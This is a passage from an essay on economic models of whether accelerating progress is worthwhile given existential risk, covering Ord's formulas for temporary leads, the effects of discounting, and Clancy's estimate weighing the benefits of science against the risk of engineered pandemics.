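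If the second objection is right, selective acceleration will tend to turn into general acceleration, and Ord's original question matters more. That question also becomes harder to test, because nobody could observe the effects of one kind of progress by itself.

A further doubt is whether a lead would last. Perhaps somebody else would soon have made the same discovery, or progress would later stall while it waited for something that no one could hurry. Ord has a formula for this too. If a lead of t years lasts until some later date and then disappears, its value is

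(flow value when the lead disappears − present flow value) × t.

Suppose that quality rises each year by 1 percent of today's level and that a one-year lead lasts for 50 years. Leaving risk aside, the lead is worth half a year at today's quality. The kind of end that humanity meets no longer matters, because the lead has disappeared by then. Most real policies probably produce temporary leads like this, which makes Ord's problem less urgent for them but also makes their benefits modest. The problem remains if the advance brings forward a catastrophe that happens before the lead disappears.

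### What discounting does to the answer

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, partly because people will be richer and will get less out of each extra dollar. That reason doesn't apply here, because u already measures the value of a year rather than its income.

Another reason to discount future benefits is that humanity may not survive to enjoy them. A hazard rate already accounts for this, so a modeller who also includes extinction in the discount rate counts the same danger twice. The *Stern Review* instead included extinction only in its discount rate, as a fixed 0.1 percent yearly chance. An economist who evaluates progress this way assumes from the start that progress cannot bring extinction nearer, because the chance is the same every year whatever people invent.

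The remaining reason is pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Ord rejects it, as most moral philosophers do. He cites evidence that when people choose between benefits to others, such as future generations, they are roughly indifferent to when those benefits arrive.

Pure time preference can make a loss look like a gain. Ord describes a case for progress that relies on this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Suppose that quality starts at 1 and rises by 0.05 a year, and that humanity ends after 200 years through its own technology. The total value of those years is 1,195. If everything moves a year earlier, including the end, the total falls to 1,194. With a discount rate of 2 percent a year, though, the value of the future rises from about 165.4 to 167.7. Nobody's life has become better. The value rises because every remaining year comes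 one year sooner and so gets 2 percent more weight, which outweighs the loss of a year.

Discounting also makes survival count for much less. With a hazard rate of 0.1 percent and constant quality, the future is worth 1,000 years without discounting but only about 49 with a discount rate of 2 percent. Escaping a year's risk is then worth about 18 days. At ordinary discount rates, the effect of progress on existential risk therefore has little influence on whether progress is beneficial in a model, so two economists who disagree completely about the hazard rate could recommend the same policy.

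### Clancy's estimate for science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023, revised May 2024) compared the benefits of science with the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. He estimated how much better or worse off the world would be if all science paused for one year.

In his model, biological knowledge advances enough around 2037 or 2038 that many more people can make such viruses, and everyone's yearly chance of dying rises. This is state risk, so a one-year pause delays the danger by a year, but it also delays the benefits of science.

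Clancy introduces the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. One more year of science exposes both the child and a future grandchild to one more year of added risk, d. That year of science also raises the value of the grandchild's life by about 0.13 percent through higher income and 0.26 percent through better health. The added risk and the benefits balance when 2d equals 0.39 percent, so the parent should want science to continue if d is below about 0.2 percent.

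In the full model, which covers the whole world, Clancy assumes that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25 percent and that science accounts for about 56 percent of gains in life expectancy. These benefits take 74 years to arrive: 20 for a discovery to become a usable technology and 54 for the technology to reach the average person. A virus could spread around the world in weeks, so the danger comes long before the benefits.

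He also discounts the future by 2 percent a year to account for uncertainty rather than impatience. He thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year that the world will change so much that past trends are no longer a guide to the effects of science, mostly because of the possibility of transformative AI.

He estimated the size of the danger using a forecasting tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end.

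| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance that a given person dies | 0.0021 percent | 0.0385 percent |
| Yearly risk of extinction from engineered viruses | 0.00016 percent | 0.023 percent |
| Value of the later future above which a pause is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

If extinction is impossible, continuing science is much better than pausing it. A pause would be better only if the added yearly chance of dying were above 0.13 to 0.15 percent, depending on how the model treats health. The top of that range is equivalent to engineered pandemics killing half of humanity about once every 320 years. Even the experts' forecast is less than a third of the break-even level. With the more realistic treatment of health, a dollar spent on science does 48 to 68 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

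Extinction changes the result because it would also destroy everything that comes after the present era. The last row of the table gives how valuable this later future must be for the extra risk to outweigh the benefits of science. Clancy measures this value in years of the whole world's present well-being. The lower figure in each range comes from the more realistic treatment of health.

These break-even figures imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days of the world's present well-being on the superforecasters' estimates and about 8 days on the experts'. If the later future is worth 10,000 years of present well-being, the added extinction risk means an expected loss of about 6 days on the superforecasters' estimates, so science should continue. On the experts' estimates, the expected loss is more than two years, so a pause is clearly better.

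The experts' and superforecasters' figures also lead to different conclusions when the later future is discounted. Clancy calculates what that future would be worth if the population stayed constant and incomes grew by 1 percent a year. A pause is better at any discount rate below about 1.4 percent on the experts' figures, but only below about 0.05 percent on the superforecasters'. At 0.2 percent, the rate another Open Philanthropy report used for the long-run benefits of research, the extra extinction risk amounts to a loss of about one day on the superforecasters' figures and almost five months on the experts'.

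Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The group of biosecurity experts had only 14 members, and neither group has a record of predicting extinctions. The two groups' forecasts of extinction risk differ by a factor of about 140, so more precise estimates of the benefits of science would do little to settle the matter.

Clancy's result also depends on what ends the danger. In his main model, only a major external change, such as transformative AI, can end it, and science does not affect when that change comes. Faster science therefore starts the dangerous period earlier without ending it earlier, which adds a year of exposure. This is why state risk counts against acceleration in his model but in favour of it in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, where technology and wealth eventually reduce the danger.

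If ordinary science also ended the danger, a year's advance would bring forward both its start and its end, so it would add no extra year of exposure. Clancy finds some support for this. Research has responded quickly to past health crises, and about 5 percent of scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned COVID-19. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1 percent of humanity will rise from 0.18 percent before 2030 to 0.41 percent by mid-century, then fall to 0.13 percent. The superforecasters expect a much smaller fall, from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. But we can't tell from either forecast how much of the decline would come from science.

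Even without ending the dangerous period, better science could help by making each year of it safer. If the period has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average, so one more year adds about 2 percent to the total exposure. To offset this, better research would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. Clancy estimates that a year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent, and he uses the same figure for engineered viruses.

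A pause could also come too late. If the published literature already contains everything needed to make such a virus, and AI will soon help people use that information, stopping science for a year would not delay the danger. The world would lose a year of medical and economic progress without becoming any safer, even if the most pessimistic forecasts of extinction were correct.
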